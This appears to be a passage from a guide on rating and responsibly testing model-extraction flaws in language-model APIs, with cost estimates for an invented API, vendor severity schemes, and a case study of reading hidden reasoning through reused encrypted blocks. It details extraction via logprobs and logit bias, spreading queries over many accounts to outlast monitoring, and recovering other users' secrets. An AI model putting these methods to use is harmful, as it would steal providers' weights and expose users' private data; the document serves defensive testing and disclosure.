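Owners use a severity rating to decide how urgently to fix a flaw, and bounty programmes often base the payment on it. A tester who stops at a limited proof has to argue for a rating without a copied model as evidence. But the tester can still describe the attack surface, which is everything an outsider can send to, set on or read from the interface. The tester can then use this description and the published prices and limits to estimate what a fuller extraction would cost and how long it would take.

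### What to record

The entries in this table describe an invented text-generation API.

| What to record | Invented interface | How the tester finds out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | Text, plus the logprobs of the five most likely tokens | Documentation and one ordinary query |
| Precision | Six decimal places | The same query |
| Settings | Logit bias from −100 to 100, which the server adds before it calculates the logprobs | Documentation for the range, two queries for the order |
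| Rate limit | 10,000 queries a minute per account | Account page |
| Price | $0.50 per million tokens | Price list |
| Account checks | An email address and a payment card | Signing up |
| Monitoring | Unknown | Only the owner can say |
| Secrecy | Public vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, secret hidden dimension and weights | The owner's description of the model |
| Value | A current model that customers pay for | Price list, though only the owner knows the replacement cost |

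Outputs can differ even between models from one company. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 as returning the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and GPT-5 as returning none. Microsoft's Azure version of the OpenAI API returns five. The record should name the exact model and the service used to reach it. Liu, Evans and Xiong study the extraction of training text, not weights, and argue that standard tests can underestimate the risk because they try only a few generation settings. A tester looking for leaked weights can also underestimate the risk by recording only the default settings.

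Precision matters because rounding can spoil an attack that otherwise works. In the logistic regression with three unknowns, the probabilities 0.6225 and 0.9241 gave the attacker $w_1 = 2$. If the interface had returned 0.62 and 0.92, the result would have been 1.95, which is still close enough to copy a tiny model. Measuring a hidden dimension is more sensitive to rounding, because the attacker has to find a sharp drop in the singular values, and coarse rounding can hide it.

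A tester can use two queries to check whether the server adds the logit bias before or after it computes logprobs. The first query sends a prompt without a bias, and the second repeats it with a bias of 20 on an unlikely token. If that token now appears among the top five with a much higher logprob, the server adds the bias first and the cheap attack is possible. If the model chooses the token but the API returns the token's old logprob, the server works the way OpenAI's has since March 2024.

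The tester should list account checks next to the rate limit, since someone who can open ten accounts gets ten times the limit. For monitoring, the tester should write "unknown" rather than "none".

A model's value depends on its use as well as its training cost. In Microsoft's guide to sorting reports of machine-learning flaws, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) point out that a copy of a model that detects spam, malware or network intrusions can help an attacker get past the original. Extracting a fraud detector that cost little to train could therefore be more serious than extracting an expensive model that writes advertisements.

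### Estimating the cost of the attack

To price the attack on the invented API, the tester needs three more numbers. Suppose the hidden dimension $h$ is 2,000, each logit costs 0.25 queries, as it did on OpenAI's old interface, and each query uses 10 tokens. With a vocabulary of $l = 50{,}000$, the final layer takes

$$h \times l \times 0.25 = 2{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.25 = 25 \text{ million queries}.$$

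Sending 25 million queries uses 250 million tokens, which cost $125. At 10,000 queries a minute, this takes about 42 hours. Finding the hidden dimension alone requires logits for about 2,000 tokens, which takes 1 million queries.

Suppose the owner changes the interface so that each logit takes ten times as many queries to obtain. OpenAI's actual fix had a slightly larger effect.

| Target | Queries | Price | Time on one account |
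| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden dimension | 1 million | $5 | 100 minutes |
| Final layer | 25 million | $125 | About 42 hours |
| Hidden dimension after the fix | 10 million | $50 | About 17 hours |
| Final layer after the fix | 250 million | $1,250 | About 17 days |

The higher price would deter a curious student but not a competitor. The longer time is more useful to the owner, who would have 17 days to detect the attack through monitoring instead of two. An attacker with ten accounts could cut the time back to 42 hours, though the price would still be $1,250.

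The price per token, the rate limit and the vocabulary come from the owner's pages. The other three inputs are guesses until the tester measures them. This table starts from the interface before the fix and changes one input at a time.

| Changed input | Final layer | Hidden dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden dimension of 4,000 | $250, 83 hours | $20, 6.7 hours |
| 1 query per logit | $500, 7 days | $20, 6.7 hours |
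| 100 tokens per query | $1,250, 42 hours | $50, 100 minutes |
| 1,000 queries a minute | $125, 17 days | $5, 17 hours |

Doubling the hidden dimension doubles the cost of extracting the layer but quadruples the cost of measuring the dimension, because the attacker needs twice as many prompts and twice as many tokens for each prompt. If the owner allows a million queries, the tester can measure the dimension for $5 instead of guessing it. Counting the tokens in a draft query removes another guess.

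The number of queries per logit is the guess most likely to be badly wrong. If the server applies the bias after it calculates the logprobs, the cheap method doesn't work, and adjusting the price wouldn't correct the estimate. The guess can also be too high. If Carlini and colleagues' repeated-token method worked here, with 20 repetitions in each reply, extracting the layer would take only 1.25 million queries and about two hours, although each query would use more tokens.

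Monitoring could matter more than any of these. If every million queries carried a 5% chance that the owner blocks the account, the attacker would have a 95% chance of measuring the hidden dimension before a block and a 28% chance of finishing the layer. After the fix, the chance of finishing on one account would be about three in a million. But a blocked attacker keeps the data and can continue from a new account, with 12 or 13 blocks to expect over 250 million queries. The fix would therefore work well only if new accounts were hard to get, and the campaigns that Anthropic described used thousands of accounts.

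The estimate also covers only the best attack the tester knows. Liu and colleagues propose a stricter measure for training text. They call an API $(l, b)$-inextractable if any attacker who uses only the interface needs at least $2^b$ queries on average to get a protected passage of $l$ tokens (here $l$ is the passage length, not the vocabulary size). That is a lower limit for every possible attack. The tester's 25 million queries, or about $2^{24.6}$, are only an upper limit on what the most efficient attack needs, because someone may find a better method. If the inputs are right, the tester should therefore report the cost as "at most $125".

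For $125, the attacker recovers a single layer of 100 million weights, and only up to an unknown transformation, but not a model they can run. A tester who reports this as "model theft for $125" overstates the finding, even if every number in the estimate is correct.

### Microsoft rates the secrecy of the weights

Microsoft bases its severity ratings for model stealing on how confidential the architecture or weights are.

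| Classification of the architecture or weights | Severity |
| --- | --- |
| Highly Confidential or Confidential | Critical |
| General | Important |
| Public | Low |

Among flaws that let someone infer secrets from a model's answers, only model stealing can be rated Critical. Reconstructing confidential training records or another user's confidential input is rated Important. An outside tester doesn't know how Microsoft has classified a particular model, so the tester has to state the classification as an assumption. "Confidential" is a safe assumption for the weights of a paid model that Microsoft has never released.

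For the Critical rating, Microsoft considers these flaws only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", and it doesn't say what level is sufficient. A tester who stopped early may still meet this condition, because Microsoft judges the accuracy that a potential attacker could attain, which may be higher than the tester's own. Measurements on an open model are good evidence of that accuracy. If the method recovered an open model's layer with an error of 0.0005 per weight, and the live interface returns the same kind of logprobs to the same precision, the tester has a reasonable case that an attacker would do about as well on the live model. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so the $125 and the 42 hours belong in the report, though Microsoft doesn't say how much they count.

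It is less clear whether extracting one layer is enough. Microsoft describes model stealing as the ability to extract "the architecture or weights of the trained model", and its example is a functionally equivalent copy. A generous reader would count 100 million confidential weights under that description, but a strict reader would say that the accuracy isn't sufficient and the category doesn't apply, because the attacker still has no usable model. There is no intermediate rating for part of a confidential model, which is what this kind of attack produces.

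### Google weighed impact against probability

From 2023 to 2025, Google handled reports of model theft under its abuse rules, which combined two judgements in a grid.

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High probability | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium probability | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low probability | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Credit without payment |

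To rate probability, Google considered what an attacker needed before starting and how likely the victim was to discover the attack. According to the surface inventory, an attacker on the invented API needs only an email address and a card, which suggests a high probability. Discovery depends on monitoring, which the inventory lists as "unknown". If Google's systems would notice 25 million similar queries in two days, a medium or low rating would be fairer.

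Impact is harder to judge, because Google assessed it by privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and by how many users were at risk. Extracting a layer of weights harms Google but leaves the service's users largely unaffected, so a literal reader might call the impact low. But Google (2023) gave model theft a high priority because models often contain sensitive intellectual property, which suggests that its own losses counted too. At high probability, the reward would be $1,337 under the first reading and as much as $13,337 under the second.

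A report was rated on the grid only if it met Google's rule on exact extraction. The attack recovers the layer multiplied by an unknown matrix, so on a strict reading the report fails the rule before anyone considers probability or impact, however cheap the attack is.

Google's newer AI programme keeps separate reward tables for abuse and security. According to SecurityWeek, a single panel now reviews the reports and pays the highest reward that either table allows. A tester therefore loses less by choosing the wrong label, but still has to meet the scope rule.

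### CVSS 4.0 ignores the price

Many organisations rate ordinary flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score in version 4.0 describes the flaw itself, including how an attacker reaches it and what the attacker can read, change or disrupt. The affected organisation is responsible for adjusting this score with threat and environmental metrics (Rapid7, 2023), so a tester can suggest values for those metrics but doesn't decide them.

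On the invented API, the attacker works over the internet from an ordinary account and needs no help from another user. The attack reads secrets but changes nothing and leaves the service running. The base score is 7.1 (High) if the scorer rates the loss of confidentiality as high, and 5.3 (Medium) if the scorer rates it as low because the attacker gets only part of the weights.

CVSS has no metric for the cost of an attack. A fix that raises the cost of extracting the layer from $125 to $1,250, or even to $10 million, leaves the base score unchanged as long as the attack still works in the same way. This hardly matters for most software flaws, because an exploit that works once is cheap to repeat. For extraction, cost is often the main difference between a practical attack and a theoretical one, so a cost estimate has to accompany the score.

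The threat adjustment uses a metric called exploit maturity. docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation of a software library that calculates the scores, quotes the definitions from the specification:

| Exploit maturity | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Unreported | Nobody knows of public exploit code, attempted attacks or tools that make them easier |
| Proof-of-Concept | Exploit code is public, but nobody knows of attacks or tools that make them easier |
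| Attacked | Someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or tools that make attacks easier are available |
| Not Defined | No reliable information, so the score assumes Attacked |

An organisation that leaves exploit maturity blank therefore gets the worst-case score. When confidentiality loss is rated low, setting exploit maturity to Proof-of-Concept reduces the score from 5.3 to 2.1, which counts as Low. The owner might then put a flaw that costs $125 to exploit at the bottom of the queue because nobody seems to have exploited it yet.

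Exploit maturity depends on what attackers are doing and which tools they can get. A tester who finishes an authorised extraction and keeps the code private changes neither, so the score should stay the same. The extracted layer might help persuade someone that the confidentiality loss is high, but a measured dimension and a credible estimate support the same argument.

*Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bounty platform Intigriti, argues that CVSS suits many AI security findings but fits AI safety findings badly, because harmful outputs don't map neatly onto confidentiality, integrity or availability. Leaked weights are fairly easy to score as a loss of confidentiality, but a copy of the model's behaviour is harder to score because the interface only gave answers it was supposed to give. If the scorer marks all three impacts as "none", the CVSS score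 is zero, however good the copy is. For findings that CVSS fits badly, Intigriti recommends a scale based on the customer's own worst outcomes. An owner who cares about copying could use such a scale to rate the copying of a narrow skill as less severe than the copying of the model's general ability.

### Bugcrowd and OWASP sort flaws into categories

Bugcrowd, the platform that runs OpenAI's security bounty, has a taxonomy that gives each type of flaw a suggested priority from P1, the most urgent, to P5. The copy in the software library documented by docs.rs' *bugcrowd-vrt 1.17.0* has three categories that an extraction report could fall into.

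| Category | Priority |
| --- | --- |
| API Query-Based Model Reconstruction | P1 |
| Embedding Exfiltration / Model Extraction | P2 |
| Query Flooding / API Token Abuse | P4 |

Model reconstruction is rated P1, the same as taking over a whole system by running code on it. P2 covers weaknesses in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so it suits an interface that returns embeddings. P4 covers rate limits that are too loose. A tester who reports only that the hypothetical API accepts 25 million queries in two days might get a P4. A tester who also shows that those queries reveal weights could argue for P1, although "reconstruction" may overstate the recovery of one layer.

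These priorities are starting points, and Bugcrowd (2021) says a programme's restrictions, the application's complexity or an unusual impact can change the rating. If the owner has excluded extraction, a P1 label doesn't put it back in scope. Bugcrowd released the next version of the taxonomy, 1.18, on 9 March 2026. According to its *Changelogs* (2026), the new version can automatically suggest CVSS settings to customers who opt in, and the announcement mentions no change to the extraction categories. A customer who uses both systems could see a P1 next to a Medium CVSS score for the same report.

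OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. Model theft had its own entry until the 2025 edition, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes. That edition has a broader entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers model extraction and functional replication together with attacks that overload a service or run up its bills, because all of them depend on an application that allows excessive use.

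That description fits large-scale behaviour copying, but it fits the invented API poorly, where the attacker keeps to the rate limit and pays the listed price for every token. The weights leak because the interface offers logprobs and a logit bias together. OWASP recommends restricting or obscuring both, so its advice fits this case better than its category name does. A triager who reads only the name might lower the rate limit, which would slow the attack without making it more expensive.

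In the 2026 edition, published on 3 August, the entry rose from tenth place to sixth (OWASP, 2026). It still includes extraction, but CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* summarises it as uncontrolled use that drives cost, denial of service or model extraction, so the rise could easily reflect worries about bills. The ranking also draws on a vote and on incident data, and according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* the two fully agreed on only one entry, sensitive information disclosure. The entry's sixth place is therefore no reason to rate a particular leak high or low.

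OWASP also has a scoring system for AI agents, which plan and take actions with software tools. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current draft to 19 March. The system starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for ten factors that can make a flaw worse in an agent. The ten core risks it scores include tool misuse and tampering with an agent's memory, but not model theft. The invented API returns text and takes no actions, so these factors add little, and the tester is left with the CVSS score.

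### One leak, from Critical to ineligible

Suppose a tester has measured the hidden dimension of the invented API, correctly predicted a few logits before querying them, and estimated that extracting the final layer would cost $125. The owner applies each scheme to these facts.

| Scheme | Generous reading | Strict reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Critical, since an attacker could recover confidential weights | Not applicable, since one layer isn't an accurate enough copy |
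| Google's abuse rules, 2023–25 | High probability and high impact | Out of scope, since the extraction is partial and inexact |
| CVSS 4.0 | 7.1, High | 2.1, Low |
| Bugcrowd | P1, as model reconstruction | P4, as query flooding, or no rating if the owner excludes extraction |
| OWASP's scoring system for agents | The CVSS score | No matching risk |

Most of these differences come from two questions the schemes leave open: whether part of a model counts as the model, and whether being able to take something counts as taking it. Microsoft's wording refers to an ability, so it favours the tester on the second question. Google's wording favoured a strict reading on both.

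For this leak, High seems fairer than Critical. The owner would lose a secret to anyone with $125, but that person still couldn't run the model. Critical would be reasonable if the same method revealed the whole model, as it does with a logistic regression, or if the model were a fraud detector and the leaked part were enough to predict which payments it lets through. Low is hard to justify for any current model whose owner keeps the weights secret, unless a defence stops the attack.

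If the tester proposes one rating for what they measured and another for what they estimate from it, a triager who disagrees can say which part is wrong. For the invented API, the tester could write: "I measured the hidden dimension exactly, which I would rate Medium. I estimate that extracting the final layer would cost at most $125 and take 42 hours, which I would rate High if your monitoring wouldn't stop it."

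### The case against rating from the surface

Triagers have good reason to distrust a rating based on documentation and arithmetic, because it can look precise and still depend on an untested assumption. If the documentation is out of date and the server applies the bias after it calculates the logprobs, the $125 attack doesn't work.

This objection is strong against a report based on documentation alone, but much weaker once the tester has sent some well-chosen queries. Two queries are enough to check the order of the bias, and a million, costing $5, are enough to measure the dimension. Extracting the whole layer would take another 24 million queries and mostly confirm that they behave like the first million. They might not, for instance if the server treats rare tokens differently, but the tester can check this by sampling a few hundred rare tokens.

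Hidden defences are a harder problem. The owner may block accounts, add noise after a certain number of queries or compare traffic across customers, and a tester can't see any of this from outside. Google tells researchers that abuse reports can take longer to assess because its staff have to review the existing defences, work out how a real attack would work and study what would motivate the attacker. A rating that ignores the defences may be much too high, and the triager then has to correct it.

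But the triager is also the only person who can do that work, since even a full extraction from one declared account wouldn't show how the defences handle an attacker with fifty accounts. The two sides disagree about how to rate the flaw while the defences remain unknown. CVSS defaults to the worst case when nobody has set the exploit maturity. A triager with a long queue would prefer the opposite default. The better default for an extraction flaw is probably the tester's rating, marked as provisional, because the owner can lower it later but can't recover weights that someone took while the report waited.

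The most practical objection to rating severity from the interface alone is the number of reports it would produce. Anyone can read an API's documentation, notice that it returns logprobs and write an alarming report in ten minutes, or in one minute with a language model. Invalid reports have already forced Google to narrow its open-source bounty. Suppose a programme receives 200 reports based only on the interface, four of which describe real leaks, and a triager needs two hours to check the defences for each report. Triage would then take 400 hours, or 100 hours for each real leak.

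The programme can reduce triage time by asking for a small live measurement with every report. If a triager can check the tester's log in ten minutes, and these checks remove 180 of the 200 reports without losing a real one, the total falls to about 73 hours, or 18 hours for each real leak. Requiring a finished extraction would remove even more reports, but it would also exclude testers who are careful about what they take. Triagers don't usually want a finished extraction either. Google asks for succinct reports and values a short proof of concept above a video explaining the consequences.

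An owner that doesn't want to describe its defences to a stranger can still give the tester a result to use in the estimate. Suppose the triager for the invented API replies that the monitoring would have blocked the account after 2 million queries. That is more than enough to measure the hidden dimension but only 8% of what the layer needs, so the attacker would have to use 13 accounts. The tester should then lower the rating for the layer if the owner can show that one person would struggle to open that many. This owner probably can't show that, because it checks only an email address and a card.

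## What happened when a flaw was reported before anyone exploited it

In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide, like the owner of the invented API, how seriously to take a flaw that nobody had exploited. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes telling both companies that customers could reuse encrypted blocks of a model's hidden reasoning outside the session that produced them. He couldn't show that this did much harm. In August, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that an outsider could read what the blocks contained. By then their attack no longer worked, because the providers had changed their systems.

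### What Green could and couldn't show

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Companies hide most of this text, partly because competitors could use it to copy the model's behaviour. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov in which a student model scored 68.4% on a maths test after training on another model's answers alone, and 76.0% after also training on approximate reconstructions of that model's reasoning.

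The API still sends the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, because the server doesn't always store the conversation. The customer's program can't read the copy, but it sends it back with the next request so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Green spent a weekend testing these blocks. The servers rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones in different sessions and even different accounts, which suggested that each company protected all its customers' blocks with a single key. A server can accept a block that the model never uses, so he also looked for signs that the model read the contents. In one test, a social security number from the first session came up in a new session on another account, although he hadn't mentioned it there.

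When he told a model to think about a secret and not reveal it, the model mostly complied, even after he moved the block to a new session. He had shown that the contents moved with the block, but not that an attacker could extract contents the model was supposed to keep hidden. He also reported a separate leak, in which the length of a model's reasoning can reveal a secret in its instructions.

Green sent both findings to the companies' bug bounty programs. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce his report, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in either finding but might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought Anthropic's answer was reasonable, apart from the trust it placed in application developers. He took the two answers as permission to publish, and published on 29 May. He still advised both companies to stop blocks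 from working in other sessions and accounts, though he couldn't say exactly what would go wrong if they didn't.

Panfilov and colleagues write that "the providers" didn't acknowledge any security implications. By Green's own account, Anthropic gave that answer but OpenAI didn't. A tester should treat the two answers differently, because better scripts may fix a report that nobody can reproduce but won't persuade a company that has understood the behaviour and considers it harmless.

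### The second report

Panfilov and colleagues got a less protected model to reveal reasoning from a better protected model from the same company. This worked with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Panfilov and colleagues didn't have the original reasoning to compare with the text they recovered, so they compared lengths, using the token counts that the APIs report. Co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner summarized the results for the security company Snyk. Across 120 programming problems per model, the median ratio of recovered to original length was 1.00 for all three companies, and between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the original length. A matching length doesn't prove that every word is right, but a model that was making up the text would be unlikely to match so often.

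Before publishing, the researchers told the three companies, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. The three companies all acknowledged the report, and afterwards the researchers couldn't repeat the attacks. According to Beurer-Kellner, the fix was largely to check blocks more strictly, for example by tying each one to its conversation and model. Green had recommended something similar in May. On 11 August, he added a note to his post saying the group had turned his idea into a working attack.

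| | Green | Panfilov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they showed | Blocks work in other sessions and accounts | An outsider can read the contents |
| AI companies tested | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Whose sessions they used | Green's own | Their own and strangers' |
| Response | "Unreproducible" from OpenAI, no security implications from Anthropic | All three acknowledged the report, and the attack stopped working |

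### Did the demonstrated loss make the difference?

Reporting the flaw before anyone exploited it probably helped. Beurer-Kellner treats the quick response as proof of how serious the flaw was, but companies also fix flaws quickly because the fix is easy or because a paper is about to come out.

Only Anthropic's case allows a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI's first answer was about reproducing the flaw, so it didn't say whether a confirmed reuse of blocks would have been enough. Green's tests didn't include Google. But the second report to Anthropic differed from the first, since it contained a new finding, the recovery of the contents, and involved other people's private data.

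Anthropic also had its own reasons to act. In February, it had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's help page on the later changes, *Preserved thinking*, gives distillation as the main reason for them and the exposure of private information in shared or leaked transcripts as another. The page doesn't mention either report, but it describes editing earlier parts of a conversation as a common technique in large distillation campaigns, so attackers may already have been exploiting the weakness when Green reported it.

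Anthropic may have started on a fix before the second report. When Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in July, blocks from Fable 5 didn't work in any other Claude model, while blocks from the five other Claude models they tested worked in all of them. Outsiders can't tell whether Green's report contributed to that.

There was also a case for leaving the blocks reusable, because customers rely on reusing them when they switch models mid-task, shorten a long conversation or continue it in two directions. On some models, Anthropic now checks that nobody has changed the conversation before a block. Developers whose software makes such changes get an error unless they choose to drop the blocks, and dropping them can use many more tokens. Anthropic started with accounts created from 31 August and applied the check to all accounts only on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. That much disruption would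 have been hard to justify with a report that showed no loss.

Anthropic's answer in May was defensible on the evidence it had, but it turned out badly. About five weeks after Green's post, an outsider could still read blocks from other people's accounts. Anthropic could have found this out itself, because it could decrypt the blocks, knew what the original reasoning said, and could have checked whether any of its models would reveal it.

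Green's report did not include a test in which one account told the model to keep an invented secret and another account recovered it. Such a test wouldn't have put anyone's data at risk. Panfilov and colleagues did something similar with public test runs in which AI agents carried out web tasks for a made-up person. They used 75 runs of Claude Opus 4.7 and 81 of GPT-5.5, and recovered the person's name and street address from both models' hidden reasoning. This shows the privacy risk without exposing a real person. It might have been enough to persuade the providers, but the researchers also had a much larger scan to show them.

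### What the large scan found

For that scan, Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions, which are logs of AI agents at work, from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. They decoded all 315,320 reasoning blocks in them and found at least one sensitive item in 1,028 blocks (0.3%), which came from 328 sessions (4.9%).

Language models counted the secrets in two stages. The first flagged 27,165 blocks, many of which held only placeholders such as a dummy password. The second judged 6,950 of those and confirmed 1,028. The true number could be higher if the other flagged blocks also contained real secrets. It could also be lower, because the researchers told the second model to count doubtful items as real.

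The headline figures of 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, include test runs with invented people. The researchers' detailed counts allow a narrower comparison:

| Distinct items | All sessions | Without test runs | Of these, only in the hidden reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
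| File paths, web addresses and other items | 392 | 374 | 35 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

Excluding the test runs, only 29 personal details and credentials came to light solely because of the flaw. The other 301 were also in the visible part of the log, where anyone could read them. The flaw could still do harm, because someone who deleted a password from the visible text of a published log might not know that the encrypted block still contained a copy. Cleaning up can even create the copy, because an agent asked to remove secrets often lists them in its reasoning first.

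### Would 400 sessions have been enough?

If the aim was to show the providers how common the problem was, a much smaller scan would have done. Suppose the researchers had picked 400 of the 6,708 sessions at random. With a true rate of 4.9%, they would have expected about 20 leaking sessions, and the usual 95% margin of error would have been

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.049 \times 0.951}{400}} \approx 0.021,$$

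or about two percentage points either way. They would typically have reported something between 2.8% and 7.0%. No provider would ignore the flaw at 2.8% and fix it at 7.0%.

Although the researchers couldn't have known the leak rate in advance, they could have calculated the largest possible margin of error. The margin is widest when half of all sessions leak, and even then it is only 4.9 points for a sample of 400.

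It matters that the sample consists of sessions, because a sample of 400 single blocks would have turned up only one or two leaks, too few to estimate anything. Sessions in this collection had 47 blocks on average, so sampling 400 of them would have meant decoding about 19,000 blocks, 6% of what the researchers decoded.

Decoding everything also added less precision than it seems to. It removed the sampling error for these 6,708 sessions, but they were only the ones the researchers had found. Panfilov and colleagues say their search wasn't exhaustive, and they expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones. The 4.9% figure is therefore a rough guide to agent logs in general, as it would be if it came from 400 sessions.

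The larger scan was better at finding rare secrets. Outside the test runs, it found seven private keys, which can give access to servers or let someone sign software as the key's owner. If these were in seven different sessions, a random sample of 400 would have had a 65% chance of missing all of them. A provider that heard only about leaked names and file paths might reasonably have given the flaw a lower priority.

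The scan also identified more people to warn. The sample would have found only about 20 of the 328 leaking sessions. Telling someone that a particular log exposes a password is more likely to get the password changed than sending a general warning to everybody who had posted a log with reasoning blocks. The scan found nothing to worry about for about 95% of those people, and many people ignore a general warning.

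The best argument for the full scan is that it allows affected people to be warned, but that depends on somebody sending the warnings. Panfilov and colleagues gave their preliminary findings to the providers and the sites that host the logs so that both could reduce the risk to users. The researchers don't describe contacting the affected people or say whether they passed on a list of the 328 sessions.

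Providers and users can prevent some of the harm without reading anyone's secrets. The researchers recommend that providers retire the old encryption keys, which would make every block already published unreadable but also stop customers from resuming old sessions. People who share logs can delete the blocks first. Neither step helps someone whose password an attacker has already read, so Beurer-Kellner advises users to treat any secret in a shared block as exposed.

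### Other people's data

The researchers decoded people's secrets without their consent. Those people had chosen to publish their logs, but they couldn't read the encrypted blocks, so they couldn't have known what they were publishing. A log can also name customers or colleagues who had no say in publishing it. A sample of 400 would have had the same problem on a smaller scale. Asking volunteers for their logs would have avoided the problem, but volunteers might be more careful than other users, which would make the estimate too low.

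Panfilov and colleagues decoded and labelled the blocks in an isolated, secure environment. They say they deleted all the recovered secrets as soon as the automated labelling and counting were finished.

The isolation had a gap, however. The first-stage labeller was Claude Haiku 4.5, which runs on the servers of Anthropic or its cloud partners. About three-quarters of the blocks came from OpenAI's models, so private text from OpenAI users' sessions went through a competitor's model. An open model on the researchers' own computers would have kept the text in one place, perhaps with more labelling mistakes. The paper also prints excerpts from real sessions with the secrets only partly masked. The deletion did not cover those excerpts, and the made-up person from the test runs would have illustrated the problem just as well.

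With hindsight, the researchers could have stopped after 400 sessions and offered the providers the list of all 6,708 sessions. Each provider could already decrypt its own models' blocks, so it could have searched the rest without revealing the contents to anyone new. It could also have notified those account owners directly, which the researchers could not do. If a provider had refused, the researchers would have had a stronger case for scanning the rest themselves.

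## When to stop, and whether finishing is ever justified

Bug bounty rules usually tell testers when to stop, but most suit exposed files and databases better than models. A tester extracting a model has to turn these rules into numerical limits, and should do so before sending the first query. It is harder to decide whether a tester should ever extract the whole model.

### What the rules require

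OpenAI's security bounty has the plainest rule, which is that a tester who finds a flaw exposing someone else's data, including OpenAI's own confidential data, must stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy of the data. Microsoft has a similar rule for testers of its online services, and Anthropic's bounty limits testers to the minimum they need to prove a flaw. People who report through HackerOne, as Anthropic's testers do, must follow its *Code of Conduct* as well as each company's own rules.

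| Rules | When the tester must stop | What the tester must do about the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's security bounty | When a flaw exposes other people's data or OpenAI's confidential data | Report at once and delete all copies |
| Microsoft's rules of engagement | After the initial proof of concept, or on reaching someone's data by accident | Notify Microsoft, delete the data, say so in the report and share it with nobody |
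| Anthropic's bounty | After reasonably proving that the flaw exists | Keep none of it, and report any accidental access |
| HackerOne's code of conduct | After showing the flaw's impact | Publish none of it without the owner's agreement |

Microsoft is the only one of these four that lists model architectures and weights among the data testers may not extract without explicit permission. Yet its AI bounty pays for confidential information that testers infer from a model's answers, and its severity scale rates stealing a confidential model as Critical. These rules are compatible only if the tester proves the flaw while extracting very little, or asks permission first. Microsoft also tells AI bounty testers to stop and get in touch if they aren't sure it is safe to proceed.

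HackerOne's rules can make it hard for testers to know when to stop. It forbids them to exploit a flaw further than they need to show its impact, and gives dumping a database as an example of going too far, but it also closes reports that lack a proof of concept or don't demonstrate an impact. The penalties for unsafe testing normally start with an explanation of the rule and reach a permanent ban at the sixth offence. HackerOne is stricter about tests of its own systems, where it wants testers to stop as soon as they come across any user's or programme's data.

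### Why extraction has no obvious stopping point

The rule "stop when you reach the data" is harder to apply to a model extraction than to an open database. A tester who reaches an open database sees the data appear while it is still on the owner's server. During an extraction, the server returns only answers that any customer is allowed to see. The confidential weights first appear on the tester's own computer when the calculation runs, which may be days after the last query.

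OpenAI offers to reward some research on the disclosure of weights, so its rule can hardly mean that a tester must stop after one query, even if the first logprob already reveals something about the weights. But the rule would be useless if the tester were considered to reach confidential data only when the calculation produced the finished weights, because by then there would be nothing left to stop.

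The lenient version could also lead testers to take a bad shortcut. Suppose a tester sends all 25 million queries needed for the final layer of the invented text-generation API, but calculates only the hidden dimension. The tester can truthfully say they never calculated a weight, but anyone who obtains the answers can calculate the weights from them, so the tester effectively has the layer. A limit therefore has to apply to what the tester collects.

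Anthropic and HackerOne tell testers to take no more than the proof needs. This rule suits extraction better than one that depends on a moment of discovery, but it doesn't give a number, and how much proof is enough depends on who reads the report. The tester should therefore set numerical limits in advance, because someone who has spent a week on an extraction and has 90% of a model will find it easy to argue that the last 10% would make the report clearer.

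### Limits to set before the first query

A query budget is the easiest limit for the owner to check, because the server can count the queries. For the invented API, which has a hidden dimension of 2,000, the tester might plan to read the logits of 2,100 tokens on 2,100 prompts. That is about 4.4 million logits, or 1.1 million queries at four logits per query. The budget should also cap the logits, since some methods read many with one query. The tester has to guess the hidden dimension when setting the budget, and if it turns out to be larger than guessed, should ask for more queries before sending them.

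A cap on the share of parameters limits how much of the model the tester ends up with, but the tester has to say how to count. The 2,100 tokens have 4.2 million weights between them, or 4.2% of the layer's 100 million. That overstates what the tester learns, because the logits of the first 2,000 tokens reveal essentially nothing about those tokens' weights. Each further token reveals 2,000 numbers, which describe how to combine the first 2,000 tokens' weights to get its own. The vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so the extra 100 reveal

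$$\frac{100 \times 2{,}000}{48{,}000 \times 2{,}000} \approx 0.2\%$$

of what the whole layer would.

Counting queries or weights gives little protection when a copy becomes good early in the attack, as it did with the small neural network that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. For such models, the tester needs a fidelity ceiling, a limit on how often the copy may agree with the original.

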